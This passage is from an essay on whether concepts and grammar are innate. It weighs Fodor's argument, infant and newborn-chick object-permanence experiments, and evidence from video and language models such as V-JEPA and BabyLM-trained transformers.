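2. The correct hypothesis has to express what the concept means.
3. A basic concept can't be expressed by combining other concepts.
4. So a learner can only form the correct hypothesis about a basic concept by using that concept, and must already have it.

If sameness is a basic concept, a child can't learn it by testing the hypothesis that the right pairs are the ones whose members are the same, because the child would already need the concept to form that hypothesis.

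In 1981 Fodor added that nearly all the concepts we express with single words are basic, since attempts to define them in simpler terms almost always fail. Even the concept "carburettor" would then be innate, with experience only triggering it. Fodor admitted he wasn't convinced himself. By 2008 he was arguing that nobody can learn even a complex concept such as "green or triangular", because the learner must already think of things as green or triangular to test the hypothesis. He allowed that people might still acquire concepts through a brain process other than learning.

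Hilary Putnam replied that evolution couldn't have anticipated every future culture and so couldn't have equipped us with all their concepts. This is a good reason to reject the conclusion, but it doesn't identify the mistake in the argument.

For sameness, one possible mistake is to assume that the concept is basic. Suppose that *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. They are the same if both are 1 or neither is, so a learner with "and", "or" and "not" can express sameness without having it already. A neural network can build it from even simpler parts. Let one unit compute *x* − *y* and another *y* − *x*, with each outputting 0 if its result is negative. Then

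same(x, y) = 1 − max(0, x − y) − max(0, y − x)

gives 1 when the inputs match and 0 when they don't. Neither unit represents sameness by itself, and training can find the weights by reducing errors. For a longer list of features, the network needs a pair of units like this for each feature, and unless they share weights it has to learn every pair separately. This is one reason why it is easier to learn sameness for familiar things than for all things.

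### Learning without stating hypotheses

Neural networks also cast doubt on Fodor's first premise. When a network trains, its errors shift its weights, but nothing in it formulates the hypothesis "the right pairs are the same" and checks it. If a blow to the head gave someone a new concept, Fodor would say they had acquired it without learning it, because the blow has no sensible connection with what the concept means. But the changes in a network do have such a connection, because its errors on matching and mismatched pairs push its weights towards detecting matches.

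Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, argues that this kind of learning from error underlies most of modern AI. It can work without labels written by people. A language model, for example, learns by predicting missing words, and its predictions are compared with the actual words in the text. According to Rothschild, the success of one gradual method across language, images and games undermines an argument, dating back to the *Meno*, that nativism must be true because no account of learning can work.

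A critic could reply that a network may give correct answers without having acquired any concepts. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) tested networks against Fodor's own theory of concepts, in which complex concepts are built from simpler ones. The networks matched many of the theory's predictions, but the tests didn't show that a network's representation of a complex concept causally depended on its representations of the parts.

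*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) provides some of this missing evidence for the structure of lists and sentences. A neural network represents everything as lists of numbers. If it represented a sentence by adding the numbers for each word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same total, so it also needs to record each word's role, such as subject or object.

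McCoy and colleagues tested whether trained networks do this by pairing each item with a role. Suppose that A is 1 and C is 3, and that the roles "first" and "second" are the lists (1, 0) and (0, 1). To encode the sequence CA, multiply each letter's number by the list for its role and add the results:

3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1)

The sequence AC gives (1, 3), which preserves the order, whereas adding the letters alone gives 4 for either order. Real networks use much longer lists, and nobody can see the pattern by looking at them. So the researchers trained a separate model, built explicitly from items and roles, to imitate a network's internal lists. When they replaced the original lists with the imitations, the network behaved almost as before.

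They found this structure in small networks trained to rearrange lists and in seven large language models. The structure also affects what a model does. After a model had processed "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they edited its internal representation to move "clever" to the other noun, and the model behaved as if the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The analysis even worked for "scientist" as the subject of a sentence when the imitation model had been given the word only in other roles, so the models seem to combine words and roles systematically.

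No designer wrote these roles into the networks, but the researchers chose which roles to look for, and a close imitation doesn't prove that a network represents "subject" as a linguist would. The result still counts against the view that a learner must start with symbolic structure to end up with it.

### The nativist's answer

Fodor's defenders can answer that learning never adds to what a mind can represent, because training only searches among possibilities that the architecture fixed in advance. As Rule and Piantadosi explain the point, a network's design determines every setting its weights could have, and learning selects one of them. The setting that detects sameness was therefore available before the network saw its first example. Similarly, nobody can write a program in Python that lets Python express something it couldn't express before.

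This is correct, but it makes the claim that concepts are innate much less interesting. A sorting program was always possible in Python, but a computer can't use it until somebody writes it. Locke's objection to innate capacities applies here too, since every concept we learn would count as innate. Georges Rey has defended Fodor by distinguishing what a mind can express in principle from what it can use in thinking. But empiricists mostly wanted to explain how experience increases what we can use.

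Rule and Piantadosi reach a similar conclusion. They think humans probably can't gain expressive power in principle, since a system that can run any program can already express whatever a program can. But limits on memory and time prevent us from using most of that power, and learning can let us use more of it. They also reject the assumption that we either have a concept or lack it, which leaves no room for acquiring one gradually.

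Some examples are still hard to classify as built in or learned. Indigo buntings learn to navigate by watching the night sky, and a bird raised in a planetarium with the wrong stars can navigate wrongly for the rest of its life. Carey thinks the bird learns a new representation. A nativist can say that it starts with something like the concept of a north star and learns only where to find it. Both accept the same facts and disagree mainly about whether a blank that experience must fill already counts as a concept.

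If Fodor's argument fails, nativists need evidence about particular learners to show that something is innate. Rothschild accepts that neural networks don't undermine this evidence. A single learning method can work across many subjects and still start with different biases for number, space or other people. To find out whether a child has such biases, researchers need to look at what it can do at a given age and what it has experienced by then.

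## Persisting objects: infants, chicks and video models

Descartes judged that the melted wax was still the wax he had started with. A judgment like this relates a thing to itself at an earlier time, and people constantly make such judgments about things they can't see. Someone who watches a ball roll behind a cushion assumes that the ball is still there, an expectation psychologists call object permanence. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought that babies lack it until about nine months, because younger babies don't try to lift a cloth that covers a toy, although they can grasp both the cloth and the toy.

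Elizabeth Spelke proposed instead that babies start life with a system for representing objects. This is probably the best-known part of her theory of core knowledge, and it has three main principles:

- Cohesion: an object moves as one connected whole and keeps its boundaries.
- Continuity: an object moves along an unbroken path, so it exists at every moment between two sightings, and it can't pass through another solid object.
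- Contact: objects change each other's motion only if they touch.

These principles apply only to physical objects. Two shadows can merge, and one person can make another move by calling out, so a learner that applied the principles to everything would often make mistakes. Spelke is therefore a nativist about objects by the domain test.

*Gestalt relations and object perception* describes experiments on what young infants treat as a single thing. Infants of three and five months saw two objects side by side that differed in colour, texture and shape. When the objects moved separately, the infants' looking and reaching suggested that they perceived two things. When the objects stayed still or moved together, the infants seemed to perceive one. This fits cohesion, and we would not expect it if infants grouped things by similarity.

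To test continuity, Spelke, Kestenbaum and colleagues (1995) showed four-month-olds events in which something moved behind two narrow screens. Sometimes an object crossed the gap between the screens, and sometimes nothing appeared there. The infants' later looking times suggested that they counted one object if the path was continuous and two if it wasn't. But with a single wide screen, the researchers found no sign that infants noticed whether the object reappeared at the right time for its speed. The main evidence for contact comes from the launching films described earlier.

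### The rotating screen

Babies can't tell researchers what they expect, so researchers measure how long babies look at events. The researchers repeat one event until the baby's looking time has fallen by about half, a decline called habituation, and then show new events. Babies generally look longer at new or unexpected events.

Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, used this method to test object permanence without asking babies to search for anything. Twenty-one infants, averaging five months and 12 days old, watched a screen swing back and forth through a half-circle, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The researchers then placed a box where the rising screen would hide it. In the possible event, the screen turned 120 degrees and stopped at the box. In the impossible event, it turned the full 180 degrees, through the place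 where the box had been, and swung back to reveal the box undamaged.

The infants were already bored with the full rotation, so if they had forgotten the box, they should have looked longer at the shorter movement, which was new. If they expected the box to be there and to block the screen, they should have looked longer at the full rotation. They did, and so large a difference would occur by chance only about four times in ten thousand. Another 22 infants saw the same movements with the box off to one side, and they had no overall preference.

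Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, repeated the experiment with younger babies. The table gives average looking times in seconds. With an object behind the screen, the full rotation is the impossible event.

| Infants | Number | Full rotation | Shorter rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4½ months, box behind screen | 12 | 29.2 | 17.7 |
| 4½ months, no box | 12 | 15.1 | 16.2 |
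| 3½ months, box, quick to habituate | 9 | 23.8 | 14.7 |
| 3½ months, box, slow to habituate | 11 | 23.5 | 27.7 |
| 3½ months, toy, quick to habituate | 12 | 22.0 | 14.2 |
| 3½ months, toy, slow to habituate | 12 | 23.2 | 26.4 |

As a group, the younger infants showed no reliable preference. A difference appeared only when Baillargeon separated the infants who had lost interest in the screen within six or seven trials from the rest. Dividing a group after looking at the results makes a chance finding more likely, but Baillargeon repeated the experiment with a Mr Potato Head toy, using the same division, and got the same pattern.

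If babies this young expect hidden objects to persist, something else must explain why they don't lift the cloth in Piaget's task. Baillargeon and her colleagues suggest that they can't yet combine two actions, such as removing a cover and then reaching for a toy.

The result doesn't show that the expectation is innate, and Baillargeon left the question open. Infants might instead be born with a learning mechanism that needs only a few relevant observations, such as seeing their own hands pass in front of things. By three and a half months, a baby who is awake for eight hours a day has had about 850 waking hours in which to make such observations.

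### Familiarity, novelty and small samples

Critics have explained the looking times without object permanence. Infants who are still processing an event may prefer to see it again, and prefer something new only once they have processed it. On this view, the infants looked longer at the full rotation because it was familiar and they had not fully processed it.

Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, tested whether infants find an impossible event surprising by varying what they saw first. They habituated each of 36 infants to one of three events: a screen making a full rotation with no block, a short rotation that stopped at a block, or a full rotation that seemed to pass through one. Every infant then saw all three events, plus a short rotation with no block. If the impossible event surprises infants, they should look longer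 at it whichever rotation they saw first. Bogartz and colleagues concluded that looking times depended on what was familiar or new to each infant, not on whether the event was possible.

Baillargeon's data count against part of this explanation. The slow habituators had presumably not finished processing the full rotation, so they should have preferred it most, but they didn't prefer it at all. The infants who saw no box didn't prefer it either. A critic could reply that adding a box made the whole scene new again and renewed the infants' interest in the familiar movement. These accounts are hard to tell apart with about a dozen infants in each group.

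Large replications of other looking-time findings have had mixed results. In 2020 the ManyBabies network of laboratories confirmed that infants prefer the sing-song speech adults use with babies, but the effect was smaller than earlier studies had suggested. The same network found no effect in its syllable-pattern study, described earlier. Neither project tested object permanence, but their results are a reason to be cautious about any single small experiment, including the one with the rotating screen.

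### Why chicks make a cleaner test

Even a perfect looking-time experiment would not show what a three-month-old had already learned, and researchers cannot raise a baby in the dark to find out. They can raise chicks that way. *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* explains that newborn monkeys, rats and pigeons all need a parent, which then becomes part of what they see. Chicks can walk on their first day and don't need a parent. They also imprint on a moving object and follow it, so researchers can learn what a chick recognises from where it goes.

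The psychologist Justin Wood hatches chicks in darkness and moves each one alone into a chamber where two opposite walls are computer screens. The chamber contains no solid objects. According to *Computational origins of shape perception*, the chicks are fed grain because it doesn't hold a fixed shape. Computers show the images and track the chick day and night, which gives hundreds of trials per bird and keeps experimenter bias out of the measurements.

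In an experiment published in 2013, Wood raised 35 chicks with a single virtual object that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. After a week, each chick could choose between this object, seen from various angles, and an unfamiliar one. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports that the chicks recognised their object from all 11 new ranges of viewpoint, even when the new view differed more, pixel by pixel, from what they had seen than the unfamiliar object did. But in the experiments of *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks succeeded only with objects that had surfaces and failed with line drawings of the same objects.

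### Objects that teleport

In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman, Spelke and colleagues (2024) used the same method to test object permanence. They first raised eight chicks for four days with one virtual object and nothing that could hide it. Each chick then saw its object move behind one of two screens and had two minutes to approach either. In the first minute, all eight spent more time near the correct screen.

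A chick could pass this test by going to the place where it last saw the object. In a harder version, one screen slid to the centre, covered the object, and carried it back to the side. The chicks last saw the object in the centre, so going there would not help. Seven of the eight chicks still preferred the correct screen, although they had never seen one thing hide another. Even if they only followed the screen that had covered the object, they had to connect that screen with something they could no longer see.

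The next experiment gave some chicks evidence against object permanence. Four chicks lived in a world where an object that went behind one screen always came out from behind the other, without crossing the space between. Four others saw it come out from behind the screen it had gone behind. After thousands of these events, all eight chicks still went to the screen where the object had disappeared. The first four could have predicted perfectly where the object would reappear, but apparently didn't learn to.

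This is strong evidence for a built-in expectation, because a learner that only absorbed the patterns around it would have gone to the other screen. However, the samples were small, and this second experiment did not include the harder test with the sliding screen. The chicks may only have had a persistent tendency to approach the last place they saw their object, which would not require a belief that objects move continuously.

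Experience has some influence. Wood and colleagues report that chicks raised with an object that visibly jumps from place to place develop impaired object permanence. So the expectation that objects persist can remain despite contrary evidence about hidden objects and still depend on seeing visible objects move smoothly.

The chick's ability to see persisting objects may come from a kind of training before hatching. Long before an animal opens its eyes, spontaneous waves of activity cross its retina. Each wave is a connected patch that moves along a continuous path, much like an object. Wood and colleagues suggest that these waves, together with a rule that strengthens connections between brain cells that fire in close succession, could prepare the brain to see persisting objects. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) tests a version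 of this idea by training networks on videos of simulated chick retinal waves, with up to 160,000 images. If the suggestion is right, the chick does learn about objects, but from data that its own body generates. Nativists and empiricists could each take this as support for their view. It would also mean that a designer could choose a learner's early experience instead of building in some of its knowledge directly.

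### Networks that see what chicks see

Wood's chambers are simple enough to copy in a video-game engine. In "digital twin" studies, a virtual agent moves around the copy, and researchers train a network on what the agent's camera records. The network and the chick then have roughly the same visual experience, so a difference in what they learn must come from something other than that experience.

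In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) trained transformers on 80,000 unlabelled images from each version of the chamber in Wood's recognition experiment. At ten images a second, that is a little over two hours of viewing, which the networks went through 100 times. Training adjusted the weights so that images less than a third of a second apart produced similar internal lists of numbers, while other images produced different ones. The trained networks all recognised the object from new angles at least as well as the chicks did. The smallest did somewhat worse than the larger ones, and untrained networks did worst.

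This result weakens the claim that chicks need innate knowledge of objects to recognise them from so little experience, but it doesn't show that chicks start with nothing relevant. The training rule is based on the assumption that camera images taken moments apart probably show the same thing, which is a mild form of the continuity principle. An empiricist can accept this assumption because it is general and would also suit sounds or smells, but it was built in before training.

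The networks also had help that the chicks didn't. To get an answer from each network, the researchers trained a small extra layer on images labelled with the correct object, usually from 11 of the 12 ranges of viewpoint. With labels from only one range, the networks still matched the chicks. A version without any labels did better than chance.

Machines did much worse when they had to act. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023), the learners were agents that chose where to go in the virtual chamber, as chicks do. They developed a preference for the object they had grown up with, similar to imprinting, but were far worse than chicks at recognising it from new angles. The images seem to contain enough information to learn from, but turning that information into the right behaviour seems to be a separate problem. All of these digital-twin experiments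 tested only recognition, so they don't show whether a network would learn object permanence from a chick's four days in the chamber.

### PLATO: learning with objects supplied

Researchers have adapted the infant experiments to test video models for object permanence. They show a model two matching videos, one possible and one impossible, and measure its prediction error on each, which they call "surprise". A model is correct on a pair if its error is larger for the impossible video, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

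*Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues, 2022) presents PLATO, a model built on the principle that infants understand physics in terms of separate objects. For every video frame, the researchers gave PLATO an outline of each object and told it which object was which from one frame to the next. The model learned to describe each object with a short list of numbers and to predict how these lists would change as the objects interacted. For comparison, the researchers trained a model that described the whole scene with one long list.

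| Principle | PLATO | One list for the whole scene |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity: objects don't teleport | 89% | 71% |
| Persistence: hidden objects don't vanish | 68% | 51% |
| Solidity: objects don't pass through each other | 72% | 50% |
| Unchangeableness: objects keep features such as shape | 66% | 49% |
| Inertia: moving objects don't swerve for no reason | 73% | 69% |

PLATO averaged about 75% after training on only 28 hours of video. It also did well on videos from another laboratory, including versions of the rotating screen, without further training.

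PLATO learned something about physics, because it showed no effect before training. But the researchers had built in most of what Spelke calls cohesion, and part of what is needed to tell whether an object seen now is the same one seen before. Piloto and colleagues therefore conclude that visual learning is enough to acquire these principles if the learner can already pick out objects. This is close to a compromise between Spelke and the empiricists, and it leaves open where the ability to pick out objects comes from.

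### V-JEPA: learning without them

Meta's video model V-JEPA works without object outlines or object lists. During training, the researchers hide part of a video. An encoder network turns the visible part into lists of numbers, and a predictor network estimates the lists for the hidden part. Predicting these lists is easier than predicting every pixel, because the encoder can learn to leave out unpredictable details, such as the flicker of leaves.

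Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA on three sets of paired videos. It scored 98% on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, again with chance at 50%. A model that predicted pixels and two models that answered in text did only slightly better than untrained networks. A smaller V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of unique video still scored above 70% on every principle in IntPhys. However, it processed each hour about 2,000 times during training, for a total equivalent to 30 years of video.

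Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system can understand intuitive physics without hardwired core knowledge. For the principles on which V-JEPA succeeded, their results refute the strongest poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, that no general learner could extract them from video. The results don't show that infants extract these principles in the same way. Babies don't see exact replays of anything 2,000 times, and the chicks in Wood's chambers behaved as if hidden objects persist even though they had never seen an object hidden.

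V-JEPA also did not reliably do better than untrained networks on solidity or collisions, two principles that matter for this debate. The rotating screen event is impossible because it violates solidity, and collisions are the standard example of contact. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such interactions may be too rare in the training videos, or that a learner may have to handle objects to understand them.

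Within months, Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) published a harder test, *IntPhys 2*, with 1,416 videos that have realistic scenery, moving cameras and longer periods in which objects are out of sight. Each scene has four versions, so that the same movement is possible in one setting and impossible in another. For example, a ball can roll straight along an empty path, but not if a brick is in the way. V-JEPA, which had scored 98% on the original IntPhys, scored 54%. The best model on the held-out videos, V-JEPA 2, scored 56%, while people scored 92%. These models were available in 2025, and we can't infer from their scores how the much stronger models of late 2026 would do. But V-JEPA's results show that a model can score 98% on simple scenes and still perform near chance when the same principles are tested in realistic ones.

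### Where did the ball go?

Two studies from late 2026 examined what the V-JEPA models predict. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) hid a moving ball from V-JEPA 2 and had the model fill in the hidden strip. They checked whether its prediction was closer to the encoder's description of the strip with the ball or without it. For one version of the model, the prediction was closer to the description with the ball in 92% of scenes when the ball disappeared, but in none about a quarter of a second later. If the ball had been standing still, the figure averaged 41% after it disappeared. The result depends partly on how much of the surrounding picture is visible. When Xie and Alanwar hid most of it, as V-JEPA's training does, the same version kept predicting the moving ball for about a second. By comparison, the box in the rotating-screen experiments was out of sight for about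 eight seconds, and Wood's chicks remembered the right screen for at least a minute.

Xie and Alanwar could read the ball's presence from the encoder's output, but the predictor failed to use this information. A little further training fixed this for one kind of case. After 3,000 steps on computer-drawn scenes of balls entering boxes, the model predicted a ball in the opened box in every scene, up from 5%. So a network can learn that containers keep their contents, but V-JEPA 2 had not learned it from its original videos and needed training scenes chosen to teach it.

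The extra training also raised the model's IntPhys score from 84% to 93%. But training on similar scenes without containers raised it too, so for these models a higher score does not indicate a stronger expectation that hidden objects persist. This makes V-JEPA's 98% much weaker evidence of object permanence.

One reason may be that the usual score averages prediction errors over the whole picture. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, measured them separately at the place and time of the violation. For an early version of one model, the two measures gave different results on 43 of 150 pairs of videos. Another model scored about 80% on continuity by the usual measure but only 54% by the local one, so some of its correct answers came from differences elsewhere in the video. But a model trained on far more video did better on the local measure, rising from about 68% to 73%.

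Some of Xu and Cai's models learned from video of what children see. One trained on BabyView, about 868 hours of video from cameras on the heads of infants and young children, and another on 472 hours from three children. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), the model trained on video from those three children did poorly on IntPhys 2. This is weak evidence for the title's claim, because models trained on far larger collections of internet video also did poorly on the test. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) is more optimistic about learning from limited experience, but its physics test uses only two frames at a time and leaves out object permanence, which needs a longer memory.

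Recordings like these can't yet settle how infants come to expect objects to persist. The children in both collections were at least six months old when filming began, but Baillargeon's youngest infants were about three and a half months old. If those infants already expected the box to be there, they had learned anything they knew about hidden objects at an age the recordings don't cover.

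## Grammar: Chomsky's argument and language models

Chomsky's case for innate grammar depends on a relation that nobody can hear, which is that some words in a sentence are part of a larger phrase. English speakers use this relation when they turn a statement into a question. "The man is happy" becomes "Is the man happy?", and a child who has heard many simple pairs like this could explain them by either of two rules:

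- The word-order rule: move the first "is" to the front.
- The phrase rule: move the "is" of the main clause to the front.

The rules agree as long as the sentence contains only one "is". "The man who is tall is happy" contains two, and the word-order rule turns it into "Is the man who tall is happy?", which is wrong. To apply the phrase rule, we have to group the words first:

[The man [who is tall]] is happy

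In "The man who is tall is happy", the first "is" belongs to the phrase that tells us which man, and the second belongs to the main clause. Moving the second "is" to the front gives the correct question, "Is the man who is tall happy?" Counting words wouldn't identify the right "is", because the opening phrase can be any length, as in "the man who is taller than the man who is short". Chomsky concluded that grammatical rules apply to phrases and not to positions in a string of words, a principle called structure dependence.

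Dupre's *Innateness and Language* explains why Chomsky doubted that children learn this from what they hear. The word-order rule looks simpler, since a learner only has to notice which "is" came first, and a person might go for years without hearing a question that rules it out. A child who simply looked for patterns should therefore try the word-order rule and make the mistake above, but Dupre says children never do. They do find such questions hard. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1987 experiment in which children aged about three to four and a half scored 38%, and older children up to nearly six scored 80%. If Dupre is right, the younger children's errors were of other kinds.

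### The premises and their critics

Dupre sets out the general argument roughly as follows:

1. Children acquire some piece of grammar, such as the phrase rule.
2. Their evidence consists of the speech they hear, perhaps together with the situations in which they hear it.
3. They have certain general learning mechanisms.
4. Those mechanisms could not arrive at the phrase rule from that evidence.
5. So something innate must help them.
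6. Whatever helps them is specific to language.
7. So children have an innate, language-specific starting state.

Plato argued similarly about equal sticks, but researchers can test the premises of Chomsky's version. The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi rejects premise 1 because he doubts that people acquire the rules linguists describe. Other critics deny premise 4 because they think nativists underestimate the evidence in premise 2 or the learning mechanisms in premise 3. Michael Tomasello denies premise 6. In his theory, children have many innate abilities, such as finding patterns, sharing attention and working out what others intend, but these abilities aren't dedicated to language.

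Sentences that contradict the word-order rule are rare, but most children probably hear some. Yang and colleagues cite an estimate that such sentences make up under 0.1% of speech to children, and they counted about 0.2% in their own mixture of speech and simple writing. A child hears ten million words, or roughly a million sentences, within about five years, so even 0.1% would be a thousand examples. Dupre replies that the nativist needs only one child who learned the correct rule without such examples, and that a child must also be able to understand an example to learn from it.

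Another version of the argument is about sentences that nobody says. We can ask "What will Selim sell?", but not "What will Selim sell his car and?" Linguists call the structures that block such questions islands. Parents don't warn children about islands, and a child can't conclude that a sentence is wrong just because nobody has said it, since most correct sentences are new to the child too. However, a learner that constantly predicts what comes next gets some evidence from what is missing, because it can gradually stop expecting a construction that never occurs.

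### What a language model could prove

Designers don't write grammatical rules into language models, so if a model acquires the phrase rule, a learner can get the rule from the model's training text without a starting state made for grammar. Warstadt and Bowman (2022), in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, explain when we could also learn something about children from such a result. The model's data should be no larger or richer than a child's, and the model should have no other advantage that substitutes for the supposed innate knowledge. It may have general biases, as long as they are no stronger than a human's.

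The model must also acquire the same knowledge that people have. Warstadt and Bowman test this mainly through behaviour, reasoning that the more alike two systems behave, the more likely they are to work alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models* sets a stricter standard, because Chomsky's argument is about what people know rather than what they say. A model might put "is" in the right place without using the rule that people use.

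The best-known models clearly fail the condition on data.

| Learner | Amount of language |
|---|---|
| Child, in one year | about 2 to 7 million words |
| Child, by the start of puberty | tens of millions to 100 million words |
| BERT (2018) | about 3.3 billion words |
| GPT-3 (2020) | about 200 billion words |
| Recent Llama models | tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) |

At 5 million words a year, a child would need 40,000 years to hear as many words as GPT-3 was trained on. GPT-3's good grammar is therefore weak evidence about what a five-year-old can learn.

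Warstadt and Bowman consider a model's successes more informative than its failures. If a model learns a rule with less help than a child gets, a child with equally good learning mechanisms could learn it too. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model might have lacked something else that children have, such as tone of voice, sight or people who respond to them. Even a success doesn't rule out innate knowledge of the rule. An animal born knowing something useful has an advantage over one that must learn it, so evolution may build in knowledge that could be learned.

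### Training on a child's share of words

Since 2023 the BabyLM challenge has invited researchers to train models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the fourth round, which adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. The usual test uses pairs of sentences such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

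In an experiment before the challenge, models trained on 100 million words came close to human accuracy in at most two of twelve categories of such pairs. A similar model trained on 30 billion words did so in six. BabyLM entrants have found more efficient methods. Wilcox and colleagues (2025), who organised the first round, conclude that models can learn robust generalisations from about as much text as a person encounters, though they don't yet do this by mechanisms that are plausible for humans.

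*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) argues that the training is less childlike than the word limits suggest. Most of the models reviewed go through their data between three and ten times, and a model that reads 100 million words ten times has processed a billion. The organisers defended repetition by arguing that people can revisit what they remember, but Bazin and colleagues find no justification for treating rereading and remembering as equivalent. The training data also differs from what children hear. Only about 10% of the second round's winning data was speech to children, and the third round's winner in the 10-million-word track used none.

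Even with these advantages, the models that Bazin and colleagues reviewed generally scored below people, and training them on more childlike text had mixed effects. This is some evidence that children learn differently, but it isn't evidence for innate grammar in particular, because the models received only text. Yang and colleagues point out that blind children also acquire language, so sight alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

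In 2024, Vong, Wang, Orhan and Lake trained a model on images as well as words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the data came from a camera that one child wore at times over about a year and a half, and from recordings of what people said to the child. One network turned images into lists of numbers, and another did the same for language. Training made the lists similar when an image and a word occurred together, such as a picture of a ball and the word "ball".

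The researchers then gave the model a word and several new pictures, and had it choose the picture whose list was closest. It did about as well as CLIP, a leading image model trained on far more data, though it had trouble with things that vary a lot in appearance, such as toys. The result suggests that a child's experience contains enough information to link some words with objects. The experiment doesn't test grammar, and the relation between a clause and its subject isn't something a camera can record. Bowers also objects, in *The successes and failures of Artificial Neural Networks*, that the training environments and learning resources of such models are poorly matched to a child's.

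### Removing the crucial sentences

Researchers can delete a construction from a model's training text, but they can't keep a child from hearing it. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, did this with phrases like "a beautiful five days", where "a" unusually comes before a plural. They found 2,448 examples among the 11.5 million utterances of the 100-million-word BabyLM text. They trained some models with these examples and others without, then tested them all on phrases that appeared in neither training set.

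To get an item right, a model had to rate the correct phrase above all four corrupted versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". Models trained on the full text scored about 70%, and those trained without the construction scored 47%. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25% by treating the four comparisons as independent coin flips. A model that ranked the five phrases at random would put the correct one first 20% of the time. 47% is well above both figures.

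In another version, the researchers replaced the real examples with phrases ordered like "five beautiful a days". Models trained on these scored only 37% on the invented construction, although it appeared often in their training data. Models trained without any examples of the real construction did better on it than that. The real construction seems easier to learn because it resembles others, such as "a few days is all we need", which also treats a plural as a single amount. When the researchers removed sentences like that as well, the models gave the unseen construction a lower probability.

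This weakens any argument that goes straight from "children rarely hear this" to "this is innate", because a learner can learn about rare sentences from common ones. But nativists have mainly relied on cases other than "a beautiful five days", and a model might learn that construction more easily than the phrase rule.

Yang and colleagues tested four of the standard cases together: questions, islands, reflexives and "wanna". In the reflexive case, "The boy said the girl likes herself" is correct and "The boy said the girl likes himself" is not. "Wanna" can replace "want to" in "Who do you want to kiss?" but not in "Who do you want to laugh?" The training texts contained 10, 30 or 50 million words, about three quarters of them transcribed speech, and the researchers removed the sentences that would directly teach each rule. The models were small GPT-2-style transformers. The table gives their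 accuracy on pairs of sentences, where guessing gives 50%. The 100-million-word text is more bookish and still contains the sentences that directly teach the rules.

| Type of sentence | 10 million words | 30 million | 50 million | 100 million, nothing removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 55.7% | 54.7% | 53.8% | 51.9% |
| Islands | 68.2% | 72.0% | 72.2% | 81.5% |
| Reflexives | 52.8% | 57.6% | 65.1% | 73.1% |
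| "Wanna" | 77.7% | 70.1% | 84.9% | 92.1% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models can extract regularities about phrases from indirect evidence alone, because all four scores are reliably above chance at 10 million words. That seems reasonable for islands but not for questions. For comparison, they also trained a model that only counts sequences of up to five words, which scored higher than the transformer on questions at 10 million words (60.7%) and about the same as the transformer on "wanna" (77.4%). So a score somewhat above 50% doesn't show that a model has learned anything about phrases.

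Chomsky's own example thus remains the hardest. Restoring the crucial questions to the training text at their natural rate didn't help. The transformers still scored between 53% and 55%, so the absence of those questions doesn't fully explain their difficulty. The original GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored 78.7%, and GPT-5.4 scored over 90% on every type of sentence in the test. A learner can evidently get very good at these questions from text, but these experiments don't show that it can do so from only as much language as a child receives.

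The training task also affects which rule a network learns. In 2018 Thomas McCoy, Robert Frank and Tal Linzen trained networks to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both rules, and the networks learned the word-order rule. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, report that a later group used the same examples with a more realistic training task, and their model learned the phrase rule. Presumably a model that has to predict whole sentences must keep track of phrases anyway, for instance to predict "are" after "the dogs that chased the cat", and can then use them to form questions. This is a good reply to the claim that a general learner must prefer the word-order rule. But the examples were artificial, so the result doesn't show what the model would learn from a child's experience.

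### Languages that humans can't learn

Chomsky has also argued that language models learn too easily. In 2023 Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that these models are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". They meant that a model would learn a language with rules unlike those of any human language just as well as it learns English. Andrea Moro and colleagues made a similar argument the same year, and gave rules based on the linear order of words as examples of what human languages exclude. If they are right, a model's success with English doesn't explain why human languages take the forms they do.

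Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested the claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* by altering the BabyLM text and training small GPT-2 models on each version. In some versions they shuffled the words of each sentence, at random or by a fixed scheme, and in others they reversed all or part of the sentence. In a third group they moved the verb's ending four words later, so that "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" became something like "He clean his very messy bookshelf -s".

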